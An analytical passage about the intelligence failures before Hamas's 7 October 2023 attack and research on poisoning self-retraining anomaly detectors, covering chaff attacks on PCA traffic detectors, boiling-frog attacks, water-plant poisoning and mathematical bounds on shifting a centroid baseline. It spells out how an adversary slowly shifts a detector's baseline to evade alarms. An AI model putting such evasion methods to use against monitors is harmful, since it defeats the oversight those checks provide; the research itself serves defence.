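In February 2025, the army published its inquiry into that night. According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the inquiry found that five warning signs had reached military intelligence and Southern Command, the army headquarters responsible for Gaza. Officials had a plausible explanation for each one, usually that similar things had happened in earlier weeks, months or years. Together, the five signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert.

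Military censors kept most of the details secret until November 2026, when Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) named all five signs in *October 7*. They were the SIM cards, unusual movements among rocket units, changes in the deployment of anti-tank forces, suspicious activity by senior Hamas officials, and movement near a bunker belonging to Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif. Israeli intelligence had also detected Deif entering an underground emergency shelter. According to Israelinfo's *New Evidence* (2026), the officials' activity was discovered at 11.30 p.m. and the preparation of launch sites at 2.30 a.m.

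Officials based only some of their explanations on precedent. They described the SIM cards as a repeat of the previous year's tests and some later signs as routine checks. For other movements, they thought Hamas leaders might be taking precautions because details had leaked from a cabinet meeting about possibly assassinating them. That theory could explain a commander going underground as well as an attack could, so Deif's movement was a less useful indicator than it looks in hindsight.

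There were also reassuring signs. The Nukhba seemed to be keeping to its routine, and at 3.30 a.m. the Shin Bet still thought that Hamas forces were in their peacetime positions. Hamas had organised riots at the border on Fridays throughout the summer, but on Friday 6 October it was so calm that one duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report. The quiet was an anomaly against the summer's baseline, but commanders took it as good news, and some left the area for the first time in weeks.

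At 1 a.m. the Shin Bet reported emergency preparations by Hamas but judged that Hamas did not want to escalate. Two hours later, about three and a half hours before the attack, it warned the army, the police and the National Security Council that the accumulated activity "may point to an offensive action", according to JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7*. The Shin Bet sent a team of about a dozen fighters to the border. The army recalled brigade commanders but not battalion commanders, and asked for two drones.

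These measures suited the attack that officials had in mind. On the stricter reading of the intelligence, a few squads might cross the fence at one or two points, and probably not that night. The actual attack involved thousands of fighters and 117 breaches of the border. It killed nearly 1,200 people, including 157 of the 671 soldiers holding the Gaza sector over the holiday. The participants in the army's main conference call that night were not familiar with "Jericho Wall", the captured Hamas plan for a large invasion, according to Ilnai, so they could hardly have recognised its first steps.

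Fear of a false alarm mattered here too, but the concern was secrecy more than money. Commanders worried that sending up many aircraft would show Hamas that Israel was watching the SIM cards. The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline probes October 6, hours leading up to October 7 massacre* describes orders to limit the number of drones for this reason. The army's investigators concluded that the troops could have been better prepared without revealing the sources. Waking soldiers and moving them to their positions costs far less than mobilising a country, so a small probability of attack would have justified it.

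### Whether Hamas meant to create the routine

Evidence that Hamas deliberately shaped the baseline became much stronger in 2026. The Amit Center, an Israeli research institute, published an analysis of captured Hamas papers that Israeli military intelligence had given it. Bob (2026), *Secret Hamas records given to 'Post' expose covert deception plan*, describes one of them, a plan for strategic deception before a surprise attack, dated 13 September 2022, about a year before the attack took place. The plan called for summoning Nukhba fighters repeatedly, so that Israel would "lose the ability to identify the moment of the attack". It also recommended more frequent routine drills near the border and more visits there by senior commanders. These measures fit the earlier definition of baseline shaping almost exactly.

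Other accounts describe a wider effort. Bergman and Robovitch date Hamas's deception plan to 2016 and write that it included deliberately noisy drills, which Israelis took for showing off. Walla's *Hamas's Deception Plan* (2026), which covers the Amit Center's study, says Hamas used drills as cover, alongside economic distraction and a focus on the West Bank. A study covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas used double agents, deception to fool Israel* adds that Hamas used double agents and gave Israeli intelligence an impression of routine until the evening of 6 October. False reports from double agents differ from real drills, and an intelligence service can sometimes expose such reports by checking its sources.

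A plan does not prove that Hamas carried out every part of it, or that the parts it carried out decided the outcome. Military intelligence chose which papers to release, and it has an interest in showing that a sophisticated enemy deceived it. The drills also had an obvious use as training for storming the fence, so Hamas could rehearse and condition Israel at the same time. The same is true of the SIM cards. If Hamas called its fighters up ready to attack and then sent them home, each call-up could have been an aborted attack, a rehearsal and a way to make Israel complacent. The documents establish that Hamas intended to condition Israel, but they don't show which of these each call-up was.

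Some Israelis drew the right conclusion from the same drills. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study by Hanauer and Connell (2024) at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes warnings from "V", a sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200. V compared the training with the Jericho Wall plan and concluded that Hamas was practising that operation and getting better at it. A lieutenant colonel replied that this sounded "imaginary". Senior officers who compared the drills with earlier ones saw nothing new.

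Soldiers who watched the border through cameras also reported intensive Hamas training along the fence, with fighters arriving in growing groups. Assabeel's *How Hamas Deceived the Occupation* (2026), an Arabic summary of reporting by the Israeli journalist Amos Harel, describes an experienced observer who warned that an attack was imminent. One commander threatened her with disciplinary action if she kept bothering him with "false alarms". His threat is the clearest sign of alarm fatigue in either case, and the observer who still warned him had watched at least as many harmless drills as he had.

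Hanauer and Connell put most of the blame on leaders. Politicians moved intelligence resources away from Gaza, and commanders kept believing that Hamas wanted to govern and could not mount a large attack. Hanauer and Connell list eight analytic shortcomings, and successful deception by Hamas is only one of them. *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* (2024), a journal article, identifies a further assumption that the intelligence agencies would give early warning if Hamas did decide to attack. The absence of a formal warning will reassure people who believe this, even while they are deciding whether to issue one.

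As in 1973, the fixed belief seems to have contributed more to the warning failure than the conditioning did. But conditioning reinforced that belief more strongly in 2023, because officials cited precedent for most of the warning signs, and Hamas had set out to create that precedent.

### How a detector would have judged the same history

On the SIM cards alone, a detector trained on the same past would probably have done no better than the analysts. Whether about 45 or 100 cards had been activated a year earlier without an attack, 45 would have been within the normal range. The detector would also have learned from the analysts' labels. If the activations of September 2022 and April 2023 were aborted attacks but were labeled as nights when nothing happened, it would have learned to treat the signal for an invasion as normal.

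A detector that looked at all five signs together might have done better. But the signs aren't independent, because one drill can produce several of them, and this makes it much more common for all five to coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that each sign appears on one night in 60. If the signs were independent, all five would coincide once in 60⁵ nights, or about once in two million years, and a detector would treat the coincidence as extraordinary. Now suppose that Hamas holds a drill on one night in 30, and that each sign appears independently in half of the drills and at no other time. Each sign still appears on one night in 60, but all five coincide in one drill out of 32, which is one night in 960, or about once in 2.6 years.

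Even on this second assumption, the coincidence deserved a serious response, because waking a division for a false alarm every two or three years is a small burden. The calculation also shows that an adversary could weaken such a detector by running more complete drills, which make the signs appear together more often. Public accounts of the inquiries do not give the number of earlier nights on which all five signs had occurred, and a joint detector's score for the night of 6 October would depend on that number.

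The Shin Bet already had some such tools. At a Tel Aviv University conference in June 2023, its director, Ronen Bar, said that AI was flagging anomalies in surveillance data and had spotted a considerable number of threats. It is not publicly known whether the AI examined the SIM cards. Bar himself went to headquarters that night because of the SIM cards, so the problem was not a lack of attention to that signal.

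Israel had stopped collecting data that a detector could have used. Unit 8200 had concentrated for years on senior Hamas leaders and had no active surveillance of lower-ranking commanders and fighters. The army's investigators found that Hamas briefed dozens of operatives at first, hundreds by Friday evening and thousands overnight. A captured fighter said he even had time to phone his commander to explain that he was going back for a forgotten grenade launcher. Such a rapid increase in the number of operatives briefed would have stood out against almost any baseline, including one that Hamas had spent a year shaping.

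## Experiments on detectors that keep retraining

We can only guess how an anomaly detector would have scored Hamas's drills, but computer scientists have tested the general problem on three civilian systems: an internet backbone, software that estimates distances between computers, and a small water-treatment plant. They took detectors that recompute their baselines from recent data, played the adversary, and counted the attacks that got through. The experiments date from 2008 to 2021, which is old by the standards of machine learning, but they measure a weakness that the wartime cases only illustrate.

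### Modelling normal internet traffic

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector of abnormal traffic on Abilene, an American research network. Abilene had 12 hubs and therefore 144 possible traffic flows, one for each pairing of an entry hub with an exit hub. They had about six months of readings from 2004, taken every five minutes, or 2,016 a week.

The detector was meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a target with traffic until it stops working. The network's operator wants to detect the flood as it crosses the network. But the operator measures traffic on links, and each link carries many flows, so normal variation in the other flows can hide a flood in one of them.

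Principal component analysis (PCA) helps because links tend to rise and fall together. PCA first finds the direction in which the readings vary most, meaning the particular mix of links that accounts for the most variation. It then finds the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four such directions, called principal components, captured most of the variation across 54 measured links. The detector treats any combination of the four as normal. It splits each new set of readings into a part that the four components can reproduce and a remainder, the residual, and raises an alarm when

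‖(x − c) − P(x − c)‖² > threshold

where x is the list of link readings, c is their average over the training week, and P keeps only the part that lies along the four components. A flood on one flow usually fits none of the normal patterns, so most of it ends up in the residual.

In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) found that two of the 144 flows, which connected Chicago and Los Angeles, aligned so closely with the normal patterns that a large flood on them would leave little residual. An attacker targeting either flow would therefore not need to tamper with the baseline first.

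### How added traffic tilts the model

The attacker in the study controls one hub, or some customers connected to it. He can add traffic, which the researchers call chaff, but he can't delete other people's traffic or falsify the operator's measurements. Everything the detector records is therefore true, as it is when a state shapes a baseline through real exercises.

PCA looks for variation, so the attacker supplies some. Imagine that only two quantities matter: the general level of traffic, which swings widely during the day, and the traffic on the route he plans to attack, which hardly varies. PCA draws its line of normal behaviour along the first. A flood on the target route is at right angles to that line, and all of it counts as residual. Now suppose that the attacker adds chaff on the target route whenever the network is busy. The two quantities start to rise together, and the line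 tilts towards the target route by some angle θ. A flood of size δ then leaves a residual of

δ × cos θ

At a tilt of 45 degrees, the residual is 71% of the flood. The detector compares the square of the residual with the threshold, and that square has fallen by half. At 80 degrees, the square has fallen to 3% of its original value. The flood is still the same size, but the detector now treats most of it as an ordinary busy period.

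The researchers compared attackers with different amounts of information. One knew nothing and added chaff at random. Another watched the traffic on the link he controlled and added chaff only when it was busier than average, adding more the busier it was. A third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but the case shows how bad an attack could get. Unexpectedly, this attacker did best by adding chaff only along the flow he meant to attack, so the preparation appears in the same place as the attack.

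To measure the damage, the researchers trained the detector on one week in August 2004 and simulated a flood in every flow at every five-minute interval of the next week, 290,304 floods in all. They chose the two weeks in which the detector worked best. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods.

| Attack on the baseline | Added traffic on the affected links | Weeks of chaff | Traffic data | Floods missed |
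|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | Real | 3.67% |
| Attacker watches his own link | 10% | 1 | Real | 28% |
| Attacker knows the whole network | 10% | 1 | Real | 38% |
| Attacker knows the whole network | 30% | 1 | Real | About 90% |
| Boiling frog | 5% more each week | 3 | Simulated | 50% |
| Boiling frog | 15% more each week | 3 | Simulated | Over 70% |

Knowing the whole network helped considerably, but an attacker who watched only a single link still raised the share of missed floods nearly eightfold by adding 10% more traffic. When the attacker added 20%, the detector did little better than chance, with a flood hardly more likely than normal traffic to get the higher score. Resetting the threshold can't fix this, because catching more floods would mean flagging normal traffic at about the same rate. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein,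 Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already reported that giving PCA more components doesn't help either.

### The boiling-frog attack

A one-week attack is risky because a sudden rise in traffic is itself unusual. The researchers thought an attacker who added 30% would probably be noticed. The boiling-frog attack avoids the jump by spreading the chaff over many retrainings. The name comes from the folk tale that a frog will stay in slowly heating water until it boils.

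The Abilene detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding any readings it had flagged. But the detector doing the discarding had learned its baseline from the week before, which already contained a little chaff, so it accepted slightly more, and the next week's detector learned from what it accepted. Rubinstein and colleagues tried increasing the chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. At the three slower rates, the detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15% it discarded more at first, but within about a month the share fell to the same level, because the baseline had absorbed so much chaff that more of it looked normal.

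When the attacker increased traffic by 5% a week, the share of missed floods reached 50% after three weeks. The one-week attack had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach the same miss rate. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short 2009 paper by the same group, describes a trade-off in which the attacker takes moderately longer but adds much less chaff. Most of the saving is in the size of each weekly increase. Three increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so traffic ends almost as far above its starting level as in the one-week attack. But no single week's rise exceeds 5%, and a detector that keeps only one week of data has nothing older to compare it with. The 52-week flight counter described earlier kept a longer history, and an adversary needed 70 weeks to double activity without setting it off.

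The researchers tested the slow, multi-week attack on simulated traffic, a limitation the one-week attack does not share. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over the six months that PCA did not work consistently from one week to the next, even with no attacker. The simulated traffic had daily and weekly cycles copied from a real week and no long-term drift. The researchers argued that steady traffic is the easy case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. That is a fair criticism of PCA, but the test doesn't show how well a slow attack would work amid real drift, which might hide the chaff or undo its effect.

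### How much ANTIDOTE recovered

ANTIDOTE, the defence the researchers built, still uses normal directions but measures variation differently. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which squares each reading's distance from the mean, so a few extreme readings can dominate the result. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median.

For the made-up readings 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the 102 is replaced with 200, the standard deviation jumps to 45 while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. An attacker must control half of the readings before he can push the median absolute deviation wherever he likes. The original method set its threshold by assuming that residuals follow a bell curve. Real residuals included more extreme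 values than a bell curve predicts, so ANTIDOTE sets its threshold by fitting a distribution with heavier tails, again using medians.

Against one-week attacks, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as ordinary PCA at any given level of chaff. When the attacker watched one link and added 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE missed roughly 14% of floods instead of 28%, still several times the miss rate without chaff. With no attack under way, the two detectors performed about equally well.

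ANTIDOTE worked better against boiling-frog attacks that increased the chaff quickly. By Nelson's account, it began by discarding about 10% of the chaff, twice PCA's share, and within a few weeks it was discarding most of the chaff from the faster schedules. At 5% and 15% growth, the share of missed floods peaked early and then declined, while at 1% and 2% it kept rising slowly, although it seemed to level off eventually. Large steps produce readings far from the rest, which have little effect on a median, but the readings from small steps fall among the rest and gradually shift it.

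Poisoning can also make a detector raise too many alarms. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes an attack on an email filter that learns from messages its users have marked as spam. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and users correctly mark it as spam. The training data is accurate, as it was with the chaff, but the filter comes to associate those words with spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter blocked 40% of legitimate mail.

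### Small lies about distance

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, presented at a security conference in September 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues attacked a simpler kind of baseline. Some internet programs need an estimate of how long a message would take to reach a computer they have never contacted. A network coordinate system provides this by giving every computer a position on an imaginary map, where the distance between two computers approximates the delay between them. Each computer adjusts its own position according to what others report. Vuze, a popular file-sharing program, used such a system.

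A computer that reports a false position can distort the whole map. In 2007 two research teams showed this and proposed filters that reject any report too far from what past behaviour would predict. The frog-boiling attack defeated these filters by shifting the reported position slightly each time, always in the same direction. Suppose a filter rejects any shift of more than 10 milliseconds. An attacker who shifts by 2 milliseconds per report never triggers it, but has moved 100 milliseconds after 50 reports. In one variant, groups of attackers drift in opposite directions and pull the map apart.

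The filter limited the size of each step but not their total. Mathematicians have since worked out how far such steps can move a baseline under different rules. The coordinate attack depends on false reports, so a defender could have exposed it by independently measuring the delay to the computer that sent them. Independent measurement would not have helped the operators of Abilene, because their measurements were already correct.

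### Two answers from a water plant

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that some detectors resist this manipulation. Kravchik and Shabtai tested detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and valves. They used data from a scaled-down water-treatment plant at a Singapore university, which logged 51 sensor and equipment readings every second during seven days of normal operation and four days under attack. In a typical attack, an intruder falsifies the reported level of a water tank so that the controller keeps filling it after it is full.

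The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network of the compress-and-rebuild design described earlier, applied here to short runs of consecutive readings. In the version of the detector that the researchers used a year later, it raised an alarm when

min over the last W readings of (largest error on any signal) > threshold

Because the detector uses the minimum reconstruction error over the last W readings, it raises an alarm only when it has reconstructed all of them badly, so a brief spike doesn't trigger one. Like the Abilene detector, it kept retraining, using only data that had raised no alarm.

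The researchers wrote two programs to poison the detector. The simpler one, interpolation, starts from a normal reading and moves halfway towards the false reading that the attacker wants to use. If the detector flags this step, the program tries a smaller one. Otherwise, the step enters the training data, the detector retrains, and the program continues from there. The second, back-gradient optimisation, runs the training calculation in reverse to work out how a small change in the false readings would alter the retrained network. It then changes the readings in whichever direction most reduces the network's error on the planned attack. Both programs also had to keep the detector from raising false alarms during normal operation, since a burst of them would have alerted the operators.

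On artificial wave-shaped signals, interpolation could hide attacks up to twice the size of the alarm threshold. On the water plant, both interpolation and the other program failed, and all ten attacks that the researchers tried to hide remained detectable.

This is partly because the detector's runs of readings overlap. Each moment appears in several runs, and the network's estimate for that moment depends on the readings around it, so an attacker who alters one reading disturbs the estimates for its neighbours. To stay undetected, he must falsify a much longer stretch than the attack itself and keep all of it consistent. The plant's physics also constrains him, because a tank's level depends on its inflow and its pumps, which sensors he does not control continue to measure.

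A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, repeated the work with seven of the ten attacks, all on tank levels, and were able to hide most of the attacks. They varied the sequence length, which is the number of consecutive readings the network rebuilds at once.

| Sequence length | Hidden by interpolation | False samples needed for interpolation | Hidden by back-gradient |
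|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 |

The only attack that neither program could hide at any length above 2 was one in which the reported level fell by a millimetre a second. At the standard threshold, this gradual attack was the easiest to hide, needing only one or two false samples, so the researchers halved the threshold for it and two other attacks. The table shows the results for these three at the halved threshold. Lowering the threshold made every tested attack harder to hide, and on this plant it could have been cut to a quarter of its standard value without causing any false alarms.

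The experiments changed in several ways between the two papers, and the published results do not separate the effects of these changes. In 2020 the researchers used the attacks as recorded. They had no access to the plant and did not know what the falsified sensors would have shown without the attack, so they had to work backwards from the attack to find a starting point for the poison. In 2021 they decided that such reconstructions were too imprecise and would distort the experiment, so they applied the same falsifications to normal data. This gave the attacker true readings to start from, as a real intruder would have. The retraining also changed. The 2020 detector added each false sample to all of its earlier training data, while the 2021 detector combined it with only the most recent part, so the poison had more influence. The 2021 experiments also left out the three attacks on pressure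 and flow sensors, so they do not show whether those attacks could be hidden.

In the 2021 tests on artificial signals, the attacker could hide a much larger falsification when the false value stayed within the signal's normal range, and was wrong only for that moment, than when it went beyond anything the detector had seen. With back-gradient optimisation, the largest hidden change was 90% of the signal's full range in the first case and 40% in the second. Given unlimited time, the programs could have made the network accept almost any attack, but they often needed several times as much false data as there had been genuine training data. Kravchik and colleagues point out that a real plant would have drifted in the meantime and made the false data ineffective, or an operator would have noticed.

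### From networks and water tanks to armies

The Abilene experiment is the closest match to a state that shapes a baseline through exercises, because the attacker only added real traffic. The attacker's advantage should carry over to any detector that retrains on what a rival does openly. The obvious precaution, discarding flagged data before retraining, failed in the experiment and should fail for those detectors too.

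ANTIDOTE's protection carries over less well to military warning. A median is hard to manipulate when most of the data are genuine, and the Abilene attacker could influence only one flow out of 144. A state, however, produces all of its own military activity. If most of the exercises in the record serve a deception, the median exercise does too, and a robust detector will preserve the baseline the state has shaped. The protection that the water plant got from its other sensors is also weaker against a state, which can move its fuel, aircraft and radio traffic together, though it has to actually move them.

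The attackers in these studies knew far more than a foreign military would. Kravchik and his co-authors assumed an intruder who had the network's internal settings and its retraining times, and their programs tested every step on a copy of the detector before taking it. The one-link attacker on Abilene did well with less information, but he still knew what kind of detector he faced and that it retrained weekly. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule can compensate by going more slowly, but he can't easily replace the feedback. A state that enlarges an exercise sees only how its rival reacts in public, and a lack of reaction might mean that no alarm sounded or that the rival chose to hide one. Israeli commanders limited their use of drones on the night of 6 October 2023 to avoid revealing that they had been alerted.

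Time is another obstacle. In the water-plant experiments, each false sample of a repeating signal had to cover at least one full cycle, because a shorter sample would have visibly broken the pattern. If the relevant cycle is an annual training season, even eight samples would take eight years, and both armies would have changed by then. Daily patrols and radio emissions repeat much faster, so a rival could shape what a detector treats as normal for them in months.

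A 28% chance of escaping detection is useful to an attacker who can send another flood five minutes later, but a government that needs surprise may have only one chance, and its preparations last for weeks. If each day of a build-up had an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, all of the first ten days would escape about once in a thousand times. The real chance would be higher because the days are not independent: they are all compared with the same tilted baseline. Even so, a detector that misses half of all single readings could still catch most long build-ups.

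Since 2021, some detectors have begun to rely on a large model trained in advance on many kinds of time series, which users do not need to retrain. A rival's exercises cannot change the model's parameters. But the model still needs a port's recent history to judge whether today's activity there is unusual, and the rival supplies that history.

A defender would also find it hard to tell that this was happening. The Abilene researchers knew how badly their detector had deteriorated because they had tested it with 290,304 floods of their own. The operators of a warning service that has never recorded a real attack would see only that alarms had become rarer, which would also happen in a quiet year.

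## How far an adversary can move a learned baseline

The experiments on Abilene and the water plant showed how many attacks got through, but could not show how far an adversary with unlimited patience might move a baseline. Computer scientists have worked this out mathematically for one very simple detector. The answer depends mostly on how much old data the detector keeps and how much of the new data the adversary supplies.

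The detector averages its past observations and stores the result, called the centroid. An observation is a list of numbers, such as one day's flights, radio transmissions and fuel deliveries, so the centroid describes an average day. The detector raises an alarm when

‖x − c‖ > r

where x is the new observation, c is the centroid and r is a fixed radius, which serves as the alarm threshold. Normal activity therefore fills a ball around the centroid. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, list uses of such detectors that range from network security to jet-engine vibration. A mathematical device called a kernel lets the same calculation draw much more complicated boundaries than a ball, and their main results carry over to that version. They do not cover neural networks like the one at the water plant.

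### The attacker's best move

The detector retrains after every observation but learns only from observations that raised no alarm. An attacker wants it to accept a particular observation outside the ball, his target. Anything he adds from outside the ball teaches the detector nothing, so he has to work from inside. The observation that moves the centroid furthest lies just inside the edge, on the straight line from the centroid to the target:

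x = c + r × a

where a is an arrow of length one pointing at the target. The centroid shifts slightly, the ball shifts with it, and the next observation can lie slightly further out. This is a boiling-frog attack in which every step is as large as the threshold allows.

Suppose a detector monitors an airfield with 40 flights a day. Its centroid is 40 and its radius r is 10, so it accepts anything from 30 to 50 flights. An adversary who wants 60 flights to pass must raise the centroid to 50, a shift of one radius. Kloft and Laskov measure all progress as D/r, where D is the distance the centroid has moved towards the target.

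### A detector that keeps everything

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed this attack in 2006 for a detector that never discards an accepted observation. Nelson had earlier helped to build a detector for email viruses, and Nelson writes that its designers never considered that malicious data might contaminate its training. He and Joseph gave the attacker every advantage: he knows the state of the detector and supplies all the data once the attack begins. If the detector starts with n innocent observations, the i-th one that the attacker adds changes the centroid to

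new c = c + (x − c) ÷ (n + i)

The best move therefore shifts the centroid by r ÷ (n + i), which is always less than the move before it. Kloft and Laskov add up these shrinking steps and obtain

D ≤ ln(1 + i ÷ n)

or, solved for the attacker's effort,

i ≥ n × (e^D − 1)

The effort an adversary needs to move the baseline grows exponentially with the distance moved. The table compares this with the effort needed against a detector that keeps only its latest observations. Both detectors start with 1,000 observations.

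| Radii the centroid must move | Added observations, if the detector keeps everything | Added observations, if it keeps only 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 |

At one observation a day, a shift of five radii would take about 400 years in the first case and less than 14 in the second.

Retraining less often makes the attack more expensive still. The centroid stands still between retrainings, so a single retraining can move it by at most one radius, however much data the attacker adds. For T retrainings, Nelson's bound is

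i ≥ n × ((1 − D ÷ T)^−T − 1)

To move the centroid two radii in only three retrainings, the attacker needs 26,000 observations instead of 6,400. He does best by tripling the stored data each time, adding 2,000 observations, then 6,000, then 18,000. With ten retrainings, he needs about 8,300.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a smaller radius also helps the defender. If a target is three radii from the centroid, the attacker must move the centroid two radii to reach it, which takes 6,400 observations. If the defender halves the radius, the same target is six radii away and the centroid must move five, which takes 147,400 observations. As with any lower threshold, the smaller radius causes more false alarms.

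### Why detectors forget

The arithmetic that slows an attacker also slows adaptation to innocent change. Suppose a detector has ten years of data on naval patrols, and the navy then settles at a slightly higher rate because it has new ships. The centroid moves one eleventh of the way to the new rate after a year and halfway after ten. If the new rate falls outside the ball, the detector never adapts, because it discards every new observation as an anomaly and raises an alarm every day.

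Nelson concedes that this considerably reduces the usefulness of such a detector. Kloft and Laskov think that keeping everything essentially defeats the purpose of retraining, so they studied detectors with a finite retraining window. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new observation displaces an average share of the old data:

new c = c + (x − c) ÷ n

The only change is that n stays fixed, but now the attacker's thousandth observation moves the centroid as far as his first did. The result is

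D = i ÷ n

An attacker can move the centroid by one radius for each window's worth of data, with no limit on the total distance. Doubling the window's length only doubles the time the attacker needs.

A window that drops its oldest observation, like the flight counter's 52-week window, is no safer. Kloft and Laskov treat it as equally easy to attack, but a short calculation shows that it can be even easier. The window's average reflects activity from about half a window ago, so an attacker who stays one radius above that average can raise activity by one radius every half-window, or two radii per window, once the attack is well under way.

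They also tried discarding whichever stored observation most resembled the new one, which should keep the window varied. In simulations with 100 stored observations, the attacker still made steady progress, and moved faster when each observation contained more quantities. With two quantities, this rule slowed the attacker about as much as unlimited memory did over the same run, but with 100 it did worse than the simple averaging rule. Tracking more indicators would not by itself protect a detector of this kind.

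### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

These results assume that everything the detector learns from comes from the attacker. On a busy website most of the traffic comes from other people, and their traffic keeps pulling the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov let a fraction ν of the new observations come from the attacker, while the rest are innocent and average out to the original centroid. After i observations of both kinds, the expected shift is

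E(D) = (1 − (1 − (1 − ν) ÷ n)^i) × ν ÷ (1 − ν)

The first factor climbs from 0 towards 1 as the attack continues, so the shift can never exceed

ν ÷ (1 − ν)

The centroid stops moving when it equals the average of the incoming data. The attacker's share ν arrives one radius ahead of the centroid, at D + 1, and the rest arrives at 0, so the average is ν × (D + 1). Setting this equal to the centroid's position, D, gives the limit.

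| Attacker's share of the data | Radii moved after one window | After five windows | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 4.8 | 99 |
| 100% | 1 | 5 | None |

An attacker who controls 10% of the data can never move the centroid more than about a ninth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than that of a detector that keeps all its data, which an attacker can eventually defeat with exponential effort.

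The attacker's share of the data also matters for methods that don't use centroids. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li about programs that learn from labelled examples. To guarantee an error rate of at most ε in general, the attacker's share of the examples must stay below ε ÷ (1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9%.

### Stopping when false alarms multiply

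The limit assumes that the detector keeps learning from innocent observations even after the centroid has moved so far that they lie outside the ball. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption somewhat unrealistic. A real detector would flag and discard those observations. If innocent data are spread evenly around the original centroid, a shift of one radius puts at least half of them outside the ball, and a shift of more than two radii puts all of them outside. The detector then learns only from the attacker's data, and nothing pulls the centroid back. The table's limit of nine radii for an attacker with 90% of the data therefore holds only under this assumption, and against a real detector such an attacker could move the centroid further.

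But every innocent observation that the detector rejects is a false alarm, which the defender can count. Kloft and Laskov add a rule that restores a safe earlier baseline if the false-alarm rate exceeds a chosen level α. With this rule, and without the unrealistic assumption, the expected shift is at most

(ν + α × (1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν) × (1 − α))

For ν = 10% and α = 0.5%, this comes to 0.117 radii instead of 0.111, so the protection is almost as strong. The rule matters more when the attacker's share is large. An attacker with 90% of the data would trigger it before moving the centroid two radii, because at that distance every innocent observation would raise an alarm.

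Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of web requests recorded at a German research institute. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and took 69 attack requests from 20 known exploits. In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector holding 250 requests. He succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of those requests.

The second test limited the attacker's share of the traffic. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball, and in theory an attacker needs between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to move the ball that far. Simulated attacks came close to these predictions, succeeding with 16% of the traffic but not 14% for the most distant exploit, and with 6% but not 4.5% for the nearest. Kloft and Laskov think that generating so much traffic on a busy site would probably cost more than an attacker could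 afford.

They also looked for a workable false-alarm limit, using 500 innocent requests kept out of the training data. They settled on 0.5%, five times the rate they had set for the detector. A much lower limit would keep learning off almost permanently, and a much higher one would let an attack through. They suggest that operators could store new data for a day or so and estimate the false-alarm rate before letting the detector learn from it.

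The agreement between theory and test is impressive, but the centroid never had to move even a fifth of a radius, so the tests provide little evidence about large shifts, in which many innocent data points fall outside the ball. An adversary can also exploit the rule in a different way. If operators count every alarm without an attack behind it as false, the adversary can provoke enough of them to stop the detector from learning, which leaves its baseline out of date.

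### A state supplies its own background traffic

A web attacker's traffic is mixed with that of thousands of strangers, but a state produces almost all of its own military activity. If it changes everything visible together, ν is 1 and the limit disappears. The false-alarm rule also stops giving protection, because no innocent observations remain for the detector to reject. A defender could test the detector on saved older observations, but these would also start to raise alarms if the army had changed for innocent reasons.

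Barreno and colleagues advise a learner to ignore potentially tainted data as the adversary's control over it grows. A warning service can follow this advice only in part, because almost everything it watches is something a rival army chooses to do.

Newer mathematical guarantees do not remove the difficulty. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate the worst damage possible from an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts to it. In their image-recognition tests, the attacker supplied between 1% and 5% of the data, far less than a state would supply. Their analysis of averages confines the attacker to a fixed distance from the true average, whereas in Kloft and Laskov's detector the permitted region moves with the centroid. With plain averaging, a fixed region of radius r would limit the long-run shift to νr, where ν is the attacker's share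 of the data, so even an attacker who supplied all of it could shift the average by at most r. But the defender would have to know the true average, and a foreign army may not have one apart from what it does.

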